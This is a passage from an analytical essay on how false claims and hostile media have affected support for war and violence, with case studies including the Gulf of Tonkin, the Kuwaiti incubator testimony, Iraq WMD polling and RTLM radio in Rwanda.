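*The Evolutionary Psychology of War* suggests why people might be easy to convince. If a group is under attack, a member who refuses to believe it may die with everyone else, while wrongly joining an attack that the leaders call defence is usually less dangerous. Over many generations, this could have made people err towards belief, for the same reason that a family may flee because of a rumour it can't check. But Snijder and colleagues point out that the British readers had nothing to lose if a stranger's country was invaded, and suggest instead that signs of danger attract more attention than signs of safety.

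The same researchers used a laboratory game to test what happens when people must supply the resources for a leader's war. They divided 312 participants into teams of one leader and two followers, and set pairs of teams against each other. In each round one team attacked and the other defended, and only the leaders knew which team was attacking. Each follower had 20 points and chose how many to spend on the contest. If the attackers spent more than the defenders, they took whatever the defending followers had kept. Otherwise all the followers kept their unspent points. Leaders spent nothing, and the winning leader took the other leader's points.

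When leaders had to tell their followers the truth, attackers spent 3.84 points fewer than defenders on average, and defenders won about three-quarters of the rounds. When leaders could lie, attacking leaders told their followers they were defending in 39% of rounds, and their followers then spent about 3.6 points more and won more often. Defending leaders misled their followers in only 13% of rounds. Spending fell over time when leaders had to be honest and rose when they could lie. Total welfare was 11 percentage points lower when lying was allowed, and only the attacking leaders gained.

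The instructions called the two positions Role A and Role Z and avoided words such as "attack" and "defence", so moral outrage had little to do with the followers' higher spending. They spent more because they thought they could lose their points. They also overestimated how often they had been defending, although a correct estimate would have earned them extra money.

Followers in the game could learn their position only from their leader and could not vote the leader out. These conditions resemble a dictatorship with full control of the news, or the first hours of a crisis. Fewer people should believe a false justification when they have other sources, but many still may. News about Ukraine was easy to find during the 19-country survey on Russia's reasons for invading. Yet according to *Justifying an Invasion*, at least 14% of people in every country believed the claim about neo-Nazis or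 the one about biological weapons, and in 11 countries more than a quarter did.

### Atrocity stories in the First World War

Germany invaded neutral Belgium on 4 August 1914, and Britain declared war on Germany the same day. Within weeks, refugees and newspapers reported that German soldiers had massacred civilians. A British government committee under Viscount Bryce, a former ambassador to Washington, published a report on these crimes in May 1915, drawing on about 1,200 unsworn witness statements. The report combined accounts of mass shootings with stories of soldiers who cut off children's hands or bayoneted babies. In April 1917, *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* claimed that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat.

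The mass shootings were real. In *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer estimate that German troops deliberately killed about 6,500 Belgian and French civilians, most of them in August 1914. At Dinant, in southern Belgium, they killed 674 people. Horne and Kramer found no reliable evidence of the severed hands, and the supposed corpse factory processed dead animals. They also concluded that the German soldiers had acted on the false belief that Belgian civilians were firing at them from houses, when most of the shots came from retreating regular troops or from other Germans.

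Nobody polled the public in 1914, so historians look at recruitment. British enlistment peaked in early September, soon after reports that German troops had burned the Belgian city of Leuven. But newspapers had also just revealed that the British army was retreating from Mons, and the historian Adrian Gregory gives that news more weight. People may have enlisted because Britain seemed to be losing.

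The atrocity stories cannot explain why Britain went to war, because they came afterwards. The United States joined in April 1917, almost two years after the Bryce report, and after German submarines had resumed sinking ships without warning and Germany had offered Mexico an alliance. The corpse factory story appeared in the British press 11 days after the American declaration of war. Earlier stories may have made Americans more willing to fight Germany, but no measurement from the time shows by how much.

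### Why people doubted reports of Nazi crimes

The false stories did harm after the war, when people learned that they were false. In 1925 the British foreign secretary accepted in parliament that the corpse factory story had never had any basis. Three years later the politician Arthur Ponsonby collected it and many others in a widely read book, *Falsehood in War-Time*. Readers had good reason to reject the stories of severed hands and the corpse factory, but many also came to doubt the real massacres.

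Reports that Germany was murdering Europe's Jews reached London and Washington in 1942, and some officials compared them with First World War propaganda. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, objected to a planned Allied statement that mentioned gas chambers. The reports reminded him of the corpse factory lie. He knew that lie had led people to dismiss true stories of German crimes, but he made the same mistake about the gas chambers. The Allies removed the mention of gas chambers from the statement.

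Many ordinary Americans were unsure too. When Gallup asked in January 1943 whether a report that two million Jews had been killed in Europe was true or just a rumour, 47% said it was true, 29% called it a rumour and 24% had no opinion. By November 1944, 76% believed that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps, but the most common guess at the number was 100,000 or fewer.

False atrocity stories from the First World War were only one reason people doubted reports of the Holocaust. People found the scale of the killing hard to imagine, few outsiders could see it, and some officials and editors were prejudiced against Jews. In *Beyond Belief* (1986), the historian Deborah Lipstadt describes how American newspapers often printed the reports on inside pages. Still, people who had believed false stories before tended to doubt new reports that resembled them. Resemblance is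 a poor test, because propagandists invent stories that resemble real atrocities.

### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS *Maddox*, an American destroyer that was gathering intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin, off the coast of North Vietnam. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours, the commander at the scene warned that freak weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports.

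President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that day and announced them on television before midnight. On 7 August Congress authorised the president to use force in Southeast Asia, by 416 votes to 0 in the House of Representatives and 88 to 2 in the Senate. There had been no second attack, as Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, concluded in a study that the agency declassified in 2005. He found that intelligence officers had left out most of the intercepted messages that contradicted the report.

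In polls by Louis Harris, approval of Johnson's handling of Vietnam rose from 42% before the incident to 72% after it, and 85% approved of the air strikes. The false report cannot account for all of this increase, because the attack on 2 August was real, the president had just taken military action, and the Republican candidate for president, Barry Goldwater, supported the strikes. Americans were therefore hearing almost no criticism, which Richard Brody argues is why people rally behind a president.

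Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution for Congress in the spring and had already chosen targets to bomb, but Johnson had not yet decided on a large war and was campaigning that summer as the more cautious candidate. Regular bombing of North Vietnam began only in early 1965, after an attack on an American base at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, compared incidents such as Pleiku to streetcars, because another would soon come along. If Bundy was right, the false report sped up the resolution but did not determine whether there would be a war.

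In this case the false claim misled the government before it misled the public. Johnson ordered the strikes without waiting to see what Americans thought. The report mainly affected Congress, which gave the president broad authority within three days and did not withdraw it until January 1971.

### The Kuwaiti incubators

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. On 10 October, a 15-year-old girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told a group of members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them on the floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story in speeches. In December, the human rights organisation Amnesty International reported that more than 300 babies had died this way.

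After American-led forces drove the Iraqis out, investigators interviewed hospital staff and found no evidence for the story, and Amnesty withdrew its claim in April 1991. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm working for a campaign group that the Kuwaiti government financed, had helped prepare her testimony. Iraqi soldiers did commit many crimes in Kuwait, including murder and torture.

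In *Policy and Opinion in the Gulf War* (1994), John Mueller compared polls from these months and found that support for going to war changed little between the autumn and the start of the bombing in January. Support did not jump after the testimony. The story may still have had an effect by offsetting the arguments of Democrats in Congress who wanted to give sanctions more time.

Bush had sent troops to Saudi Arabia in August and decided at the end of October to double their number, which made an offensive possible. The incubator story is most likely to have mattered in the Senate, which authorised the war on 12 January 1991 by 52 votes to 47. The resolution would have failed if three supporters had voted against it. Several senators had mentioned the story in speeches, but they may have made up their minds for other reasons.

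Newspapers and broadcasters still spread such stories. Scherling (2026), in *Fog of War*, analysed 37 articles about three accusations: that Russia paid the Taliban bounties for attacks, that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave his soldiers Viagra so they would commit mass rape, and that Hamas beheaded babies on 7 October 2023. Journalists relied heavily on anonymous officials and on witnesses with a stake in the conflict. News organisations repeated one another's claims and gave much less attention to later debunkings. Scherling argues that such reporting helps win consent for escalation, but an analysis of articles cannot show how readers reacted. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people on 7 October, most of them civilians, so Israelis and their supporters had reason for anger without the false claim about babies.

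### Iraq's alleged weapons and ties to al-Qaeda

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush and senior officials spent more than a year making the case against Iraq. They said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological or chemical weapons) and close ties to al-Qaeda, which had carried out the attacks. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" about the weapons. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American evidence to the UN Security Council. The invasion began on 19 March.

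Both claims were false. American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The official commission on the September 11 attacks found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda to attack the United States. Al-Qaeda grew strong in Iraq only after the invasion. Historians still disagree about whether Bush's government deceived the public or was misled by its intelligence agencies.

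Bush asked for a new plan for war with Iraq in November 2001. In July 2002 the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, returned from Washington and told Prime Minister Tony Blair that officials there saw war as inevitable, according to minutes that a newspaper later published. Congress voted to authorise force in October 2002.

Most Americans were willing to fight Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, before they heard most of the government's case. In Gallup polls, support for sending troops to remove him rose from 52% in February 2001 to 74% that November. According to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* (2023), 73% of Americans favoured military action in January 2002, a few weeks before President Bush began to make the case for war in his annual address to Congress. More than half favoured it even if thousands of American troops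 became casualties.

In the months before the invasion, support was between 55% and 68%. The attacks of 11 September therefore raised support much more than the campaign about weapons did. The campaign may have kept support from falling further as time passed after the attacks, but we cannot tell from the polls what would have happened without it.

Some of the false beliefs were also older than the campaign. In October 2002, 66% of Americans told Pew that Saddam had helped the September 11 terrorists. Bush and other senior officials never directly accused him of planning the attacks, though they often mentioned Iraq and al-Qaeda together. The political scientists Scott Althaus and Devon Largio traced the belief back to 13 September 2001, when 78% of people polled thought it at least somewhat likely that he was personally involved. Many Americans had suspected Saddam at once because he was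 a familiar enemy, and the government's hints probably sustained that suspicion.

The belief that Iraq had dangerous weapons did not make most people want an immediate war. In October 2002, 65% thought Saddam was close to having nuclear weapons, and another 14% thought he already had them. Yet in a CBS News poll in late February 2003, only 31% agreed that the danger was so clear that the United States needed to act now, and 62% wanted to give the UN inspectors more time. When Bush went to war a few weeks later without the UN's approval, a majority supported the decision anyway.

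### Did false beliefs cause support for the Iraq War?

In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) tried to explain this change of mind. They suspected that Americans had come to believe things that made the war look legitimate. From January to September 2003 they ran seven polls with 8,634 respondents in total, drawn from a panel that the polling firm Knowledge Networks had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers.

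The January poll, taken two months before the invasion, asked whether people would agree with a decision to go to war if the UN Security Council refused to approve it. Among those who thought they had seen conclusive evidence that Iraq played an important part in the September 11 attacks, 56% said yes. The share was 42% among those who had seen no such evidence but believed Iraq had played such a part, and 9% among those who were not convinced.

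Between June and September, the researchers asked about three false claims: that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that they had found clear evidence of Saddam working closely with al-Qaeda, and that most people in the world had favoured the war. They counted only plainly false beliefs, so they left out the belief that Iraq had possessed weapons before the war, because the intelligence agencies had shared it. Of the 1,362 people who answered all three questions, 60% believed at least one of the claims. The al-Qaeda claim was the most widely believed, at 48% on average, while 22% thought that the weapons had been found.

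Most people who believed none of the three claims opposed the war, and only 23% supported it. Support was 53% among those who believed one, 78% among those who believed two and 86% among those who believed all three, according to The Austin Chronicle. Kull said the researchers could not assert that the false beliefs had created the support, but he thought support would probably have been substantially lower without them.

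The false beliefs may have led people to support the war, or motivated reasoning may have led supporters to accept the false beliefs. Trust in Bush could also have produced both the beliefs and the support.

The order of events rules out part of the first explanation. The belief that American forces had found weapons in Iraq could not have persuaded anyone to support the invasion in March, because the forces had not yet been able to search. It could only have helped people keep supporting the war. The belief that Iraq was involved in September 11 came before the invasion and could have persuaded people to support it, but some Americans may have accepted the claim because they already wanted to remove Saddam.

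Kull tested whether political bias alone explained the false beliefs by asking people where they got their news. Nieman Reports' *The Press and Public Misperceptions About the Iraq War* explains that, if it did, the beliefs should follow people's politics regardless of their news source. Instead, 23% of those who relied on public radio or television held at least one of the false beliefs, compared with 47% to 71% of those who relied on newspapers or on most of the other television networks. PIPA's *Misperceptions, the Media and the Iraq War* (2003), the summary from Kull's polling programme at the University of Maryland, reports that people who mainly watched Fox News were significantly more likely to hold false beliefs. This suggests that the news misinformed some people, although supporters of the war may also have chosen channels that matched their views.

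As the weapons failed to appear, the share of Americans who said that going to war had been the right decision fell from 68% in May 2003 to 57% in November. The share who thought that the United States had found the weapons also fell, from 34% in May to 24% in September. Disappointment over the weapons may explain part of the drop in support for the war, but by November an insurgency was also killing American soldiers. Most people who accepted that the weapons had not been found did not turn against the war at once.

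Some supporters of the Iraq war found new explanations for the failure to find weapons. The political scientist Brian Gaines and colleagues surveyed the same Illinois students several times between 2003 and 2004. Students of all political views came to accept that nobody had found weapons. Strong Republicans, however, tended to conclude that Iraq had moved or destroyed them, or that the searchers had not yet found them, and they continued to support the war. They accepted the fact without changing their opinion, as people often did in the experiments with fact-checks about Ukraine.

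False beliefs therefore probably accounted for some of the support for the Iraq War, since in Van Prooijen's experiments an invented plot raised support even for an imaginary war. But they probably accounted for less than the difference between 23% and 86% suggests, and the polls from early 2002 make it hard to believe that they created most of the support.

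## Has hostile broadcasting or social media caused violence?

Hostile media have probably caused some violence, but the best estimates of their share of it are much smaller than popular accounts suggest. Violence is also harder to bring about than support for a war, because joining a massacre means killing people, often neighbours, which is a much bigger step than approving of an invasion in a poll.

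The effect of hateful media is hard to measure because they are most popular where hatred is already common. Listeners choose stations that match their views, and a hateful station's owners have reason to put its transmitter where they expect a willing audience. If more people were killed where more people listened, that alone would not show that the broadcasts caused the killing. The polls on Iraq have the same problem, since people who already supported the war may have preferred Fox News.

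Researchers cannot ethically broadcast calls for murder to randomly chosen villages, so economists have looked for accidents that determined who could receive a message, such as the position of hills. FM radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a hill can block the signal to one village and leave the next with clear reception. Benjamin Olken used this in 2009 to study how television and radio affected village life in Indonesia, and other economists then used the method to study ethnic hatred.

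### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1990 a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, invaded Rwanda, where Hutus were the large majority and Tutsis about a tenth of the population. On 6 April 1994, attackers shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists seized power, and by late July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, as well as many Hutus who opposed them.

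Hutu hardliners founded a private radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in 1993. Its music, gossip and phone-in shows quickly made it Rwanda's most popular station. Its presenters falsely portrayed Tutsi civilians in general as accomplices of the rebels and described killing them as self-defence. They called Tutsis cockroaches, and sometimes named people on air and told listeners where to find them.

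Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing in Rwanda the radio station RTLM caused, using the fact that hills block radio signals. RTLM had one transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a weaker one in Kigali, the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott used broadcast-planning software to predict which 90-metre squares of the country could receive the signal, then calculated the share of each village with reception. The number of participants came from the records of the gacaca courts, the local courts that tried people for the genocide. Nationwide, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals.

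The founders may have placed the transmitters where they expected support, so a simple comparison of villages with and without reception would mislead. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and allowed for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to stand in the way. They were unrelated to a village's population or its distance from roads, towns and the border, as one would expect if they were accidental. In simplified form, the equation was:

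log(h) = βr + commune and village characteristics

Here h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of the village with reception, from 0 to 1. The estimate of β was about 0.5, so a village with full reception had 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than a similar village with none.

The courts may have prosecuted more people in some villages for reasons unrelated to how many had taken part. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore checked the result against a survey of about 2,400 households from 1999 and 2000, in which women reported how many of their children had died. More children had died where RTLM's reception was better, but only among women who had lived in the same village during the genocide.

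In another check, reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, which makes it unlikely that radio in general was responsible. But in March 1992 Radio Rwanda had broadcast a false warning that Tutsis were about to attack Hutus in the Bugesera region, where Hutus then killed hundreds of Tutsis. By 1994 its broadcasts were much less extreme than RTLM's, so the comparison measures the effect of more extreme propaganda better than the effect of propaganda in general.

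RTLM also increased violence in places its signal did not reach. Yanagizawa-Drott found that militia violence in a village was higher when more people in other villages within 10 kilometres had reception, but he found no effect beyond that distance. Militia members who heard the broadcasts may have recruited others nearby or driven to neighbouring villages to lead attacks. One killer told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that enthusiastic reinforcements from outside put more pressure on local men than anything else.

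Yanagizawa-Drott used the equations to estimate how many people the courts would have prosecuted if no village had received RTLM. The estimate was about 51,000 lower than the actual number, a difference equal to 10% of all participants. About 22,000 of the 51,000 were militia participants, or 29% of the militia total. Reception in their own villages accounted for about 6,000 of them, and reception in nearby villages for about 16,000. RTLM accounted for only 6.5% of violence by individuals, and he found no sign that reception in neighbouring villages affected it.

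The figure for nearby villages is the least certain. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about a quarter of the central estimate, so militias may have spread much less violence between villages than the total implies. Yanagizawa-Drott also estimated that the station caused about 50,000 deaths, but this assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

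### What the killers said about RTLM

The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that the popular image of a "radio machete" greatly exaggerated the power of the station RTLM. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a shorter version of the argument, starts with the station's reach. A Rwandan radio technician testified at the international tribunal for Rwanda that the Kigali transmitter covered the capital and a few areas to its south and east, and that the station's other transmitter reached part of the west. But people killed Tutsis across nearly the whole country.

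Timing was a second objection. The killing began immediately after the president's death in some regions, but two weeks or more later in others. Straus compared these dates with four possible maps of RTLM's coverage, and none clearly matched. Some of the earliest killing was in the north-west, where mountains should have blocked much of the signal. That region was also a political base of the Hutu hardliners, who could have started the killing early without help from radio.

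The most extreme broadcasts also came late. Straus analysed transcripts of 34 broadcasts and found that inflammatory language was more frequent from mid-May, when most of the killing of Tutsi civilians was over. But only four of the transcripts date from the first month of the genocide, which is too few to show what listeners usually heard then.

Straus's most direct evidence is a 2002 survey of 210 randomly chosen perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide in 15 prisons, all of whom had confessed and been sentenced. Of those who answered, 85% said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person, for example at home, in a bar or at a market. Prisoners may conceal their motives, but one might expect those trying to reduce their own responsibility to blame the radio.

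These answers are compatible with an estimate of 10%. A man recruited by a militia leader would truthfully say that radio was not why he took part, even if the leader was acting on what he had heard on RTLM. Straus's survey gives this explanation some support. Perpetrators who said that radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have led others. Straus could not tell whether the broadcasts had made them more violent or the most violent men had been drawn to the station.

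Other objections concern the hill method. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that reception in a village does not show who listened. People in Zambia and Kenya often carried portable radios to work, and Rwandans probably did the same. Rwandans without a radio also listened at other people's houses. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Random errors in measuring who was exposed would usually make RTLM's effect look smaller than it was, but errors linked to the terrain could bias the estimate in either direction.

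Danning also tested whether knowing a village's RTLM reception helped to predict its violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's model predicted which of two randomly chosen villages had more participants, and it was right 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without them. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who analysed the data by commune instead of village, found no significant relationship between coverage and killing. In previous work, Nyseth Brehm had found that killing started earlier in communes with better RTLM coverage.

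The prediction test weakens the case for a large effect but does not rule out a modest one. Most villages had poor reception, and the model already included the commune and the terrain, which explained much of the variation in violence. A cause responsible for a tenth of the killing could easily add little to the model's accuracy. Nyseth Brehm's result is also hard to interpret, because comparing whole communes loses the local differences in reception that the method relies on.

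The evidence therefore rules out the claim that RTLM was the main reason ordinary Hutus killed. Straus accepts that the station set off some attacks, particularly around Kigali, encouraged some of the most violent men and helped hardliners gain dominance over moderate Hutus. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published after Yanagizawa-Drott's study, reaches much the same conclusion. Ten per cent remains the best estimate of RTLM's total effect, but it rests on one set of court records and a predicted map of reception.

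### Serbian radio in Croatia

RTLM's presenters meant to incite their listeners, but broadcasts can also increase hostility among people they were not meant for, as Serbian radio did in Croatia. In the war of 1991 to 1995, which killed about 20,000 people, Serbia supported an uprising by Croatia's Serb minority against Croatian independence. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border, where some residents could receive Serbian public radio. The stations' official purpose was to strengthen Serbian national identity, and their coverage of neighbouring countries was mainly about war and war crimes.

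The researchers drove to 139 villages with an ordinary portable radio and found that 16 of them received at least one of the stations. They also surveyed 70 people in nine villages to check whether people listened. Of those in villages with reception, 74% said they listened to Serbian radio at least sometimes. Croats can easily understand Serbian, and media experts told the researchers that many people tuned in to hear singers they had liked when Croatia and Serbia were both part of Yugoslavia.

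In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties received 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in villages with Serbian radio than in similar villages without it, a large increase given their average of about 7%. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common in the centres of the villages with Serbian radio. Hungarian radio, which few Croats can understand, had no effect on the vote.

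DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that the broadcasts changed the votes of only 3% to 4% of the people exposed to them. That could matter in a close race, but most listeners evidently kept their opinions.

A laboratory experiment separated the effect of the programmes from other differences between villages. Eighty ethnic Croatian students in Vukovar, a city the war had devastated, listened to recordings of Croatian radio. For some, the recordings also included either Serbian public radio or B92, a private Serbian station more neutral towards Croats. Those who heard either Serbian station became more hostile to Serbs, and public radio had the larger effect. Their attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

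The broadcasts could have had this effect without containing falsehoods. Croats who heard Serbian nationalists may have learned, correctly, that such people still had influence in Belgrade. The study measured votes, graffiti and attitudes, none of which shows that anyone became more willing to attack Serbs. It does show how a government's message to its own citizens can provoke people in a neighbouring country.

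### False stories about the Rohingya in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, and the government denies most of them citizenship. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked about 30 police posts and an army base, killing a dozen members of the security forces. The army responded with massacres and rapes, and burned villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and UN investigators called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

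The armed group's attacks were real, but officials and soldiers also reported false ones. In September 2017, reporters on a government tour received photographs that supposedly showed Muslims setting fire to their own homes. The reporters recognised one of the "Muslims" as a Hindu woman they had just met among displaced people. In 2018, the army published a book that presented a photograph of bodies floating in a river as evidence of Rohingya killing Buddhists. Reuters found that the photograph came from Bangladesh's war of independence in 1971.

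The army also secretly spread such stories on Facebook, which was how most people in Myanmar used the internet. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had spread hatred through pages they ran that appeared to be about pop stars, beauty queens or other harmless subjects. It also reported that in September 2017 military intelligence used Facebook's messaging service to warn Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack and to tell Muslims that Buddhist monks were organising protests against them. The apparent aim was to make both groups feel they needed the army's protection.

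In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who led a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis. The mission was more cautious in its report that September. It said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence still needed a thorough, independent examination. It did conclude that Facebook had been useful to people seeking to spread hate and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. It also called for the army's commanders to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

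Facebook removed the account of Myanmar's commander-in-chief in August 2018 and acknowledged that November that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its service to incite violence. That acknowledgement does not establish how many deaths the posts caused. The army planned and carried out most of the killing, and soldiers follow orders whether or not they have seen such posts. The false stories may have mattered more for civilians who joined the attacks, and for the many people in the country who defended the army afterwards.

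Nobody has found a natural experiment that would isolate the effect of the posts in Myanmar, as Rwanda's hills did for radio by blocking the signal in some villages. A 2017 study that Danning cites found less violent ethnic conflict in parts of Myanmar with better mobile phone coverage. But phones carry far more than hate speech, and the study appeared too early to cover the army's campaign. At most, it shows that expanding communications technology does not always increase violence.

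### Facebook outages in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) uses Facebook's technical failures in Germany to study attacks on refugees there. About a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. Two German organisations recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, including 2,226 cases of property damage to refugee homes, 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks.

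The researchers counted weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They estimated Facebook use in each of 4,466 municipalities by counting the local users of that page. In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks increased more where the page had more users. The same was true when they measured Facebook use by counting local users of Nutella's German page, which is unrelated to politics.

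Müller and Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts surged, attacks on refugees increased more in towns with many Facebook users. This difference disappeared during nationwide Facebook outages and in towns with serious internet disruptions. Since outages don't change a town's politics, this helps to rule out the possibility that towns with many Facebook users were already more prone to violence when refugees were in the news. Posts on the AfD page about the European Union or Muslims did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between anti-refugee posts and attacks was also weaker in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election drew attention away from refugees.

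The outages provide less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. Only about nine of the 111 weeks had a major Facebook outage. There were hundreds of local disruptions, but the average municipality recorded one incident about every 150 weeks. At that rate, one would expect only a few attacks during all the disruptions combined, even if Facebook had no effect. The measure of Facebook use is also rough, since the researchers could locate only about eight AfD users in the average municipality. The pattern across several tests makes a causal effect plausible, but its size is uncertain.

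The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* reported from an earlier version of Müller and Schwarz's study that attacks increased by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. This figure compares towns and does not mean that Facebook caused a third of the attacks. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media spreads hatred that already has other causes, and do not claim that it creates such crimes "out of thin air".

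In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act, which required large social media companies to remove hateful posts within 24 hours or risk heavy fines. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that after the law, far-right users wrote fewer toxic posts and anti-refugee hate crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This supports the outage study with a different method, although two of its three researchers also worked on the outage study and other things changed in Germany at the time.

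Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, found similar evidence in the United States. Twitter was more popular in some counties partly because people from those counties had joined it at a festival in Texas in 2007, and they used this accident to estimate Twitter's effect. Anti-Muslim hate crimes increased more after the 2016 presidential primaries in counties where more people used Twitter. Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted hate crimes over the following days, though events in the news may have prompted both.

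### When media turn hostility into violence

In these cases, media seem to have the most influence on people who are already hostile. Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2019 that VK, Russia's largest social network, increased ethnic hate crimes only in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before the network existed. Propaganda broadcast to everyone can therefore backfire, and a change in the national average may hide opposite effects in different towns.

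Education may make people less susceptible to hostile broadcasts. In Rwanda, the effect of RTLM's broadcasts was about half as large in areas where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott's explanation is that people who could read had access to newspapers with other views. People also responded less to the broadcasts where Tutsis made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier. Schooling and the size of the Tutsi minority were not randomly assigned, so other differences between these areas could explain both results.

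How the authorities respond probably matters more than the medium. RTLM's presenters made clear that the government wanted Hutus to kill Tutsis and would not punish them for it, and militias were ready to organise the killing. In Myanmar, the army itself did most of the killing. In Germany, the police investigated attacks on refugees, and most of the incidents involved property. No study has compared these countries directly, but a message that reaches isolated individuals in a functioning state is unlikely to produce a massacre on its own.

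Beliefs about the enemy's motives may also matter. *A fundamental cognitive bias increases support for violence against civilians* reports studies with 2,462 participants during the war between Israel and Hamas. Participants tended to overestimate how much hatred motivated the other side's violence and underestimate how much self-defence did. Those with a stronger bias were more likely to support violence against civilians, even after controlling for ideology, dehumanisation and perceived threat. RTLM encouraged a similar belief when it told Hutus that Tutsis wanted to dominate them. The studies measured support for violence, not violence itself, and did not test what caused the bias.

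Radio can also reduce violence. Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes found in 2020 that broadcasts urging members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to defect and go home reduced deaths in the areas that received more of these broadcasts. Like the result from Rwanda, this one concerns armed men who were already deciding whether to fight.

During the genocide, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam the radio station RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, citing Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech among other objections. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part in the killing if RTLM had never existed. Jamming it during the genocide would have had a smaller effect, because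 the station had been broadcasting since 1993 and the killing began within hours of the president's death. The hardliners might also have found another way to spread their message.

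## How can a false belief about an enemy make itself true?

When both sides have weapons, a false alarm can create a real threat. One side mobilises because it expects an attack, the other sees this and mobilises too, and each now has a reason to strike first. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy as Merton defined it, and game theory shows how it can happen even if neither side wants a war. In real crises, the people who acted on a false alarm usually had other reasons to fight too, and those reasons explain much of what happened. Radio presenters in Rwanda also spread a false alarm, describing Tutsi civilians as a threat, but nothing their listeners did made the claim true.

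### The security dilemma

A state that buys weapons to protect itself usually also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbours can't be sure why it is arming, so they may arm too, which leaves everyone less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. When Germany also built a strong navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. Jervis calls this view half correct. Germany did build its fleet with Britain in mind, but the British overlooked how easily their own navy could seize German colonies and trade.

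Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. Leaders may not notice that their own weapons frighten others, and may then take the other side's reaction as proof of aggression. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation that thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical warning that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO could only be a sign of guilt.

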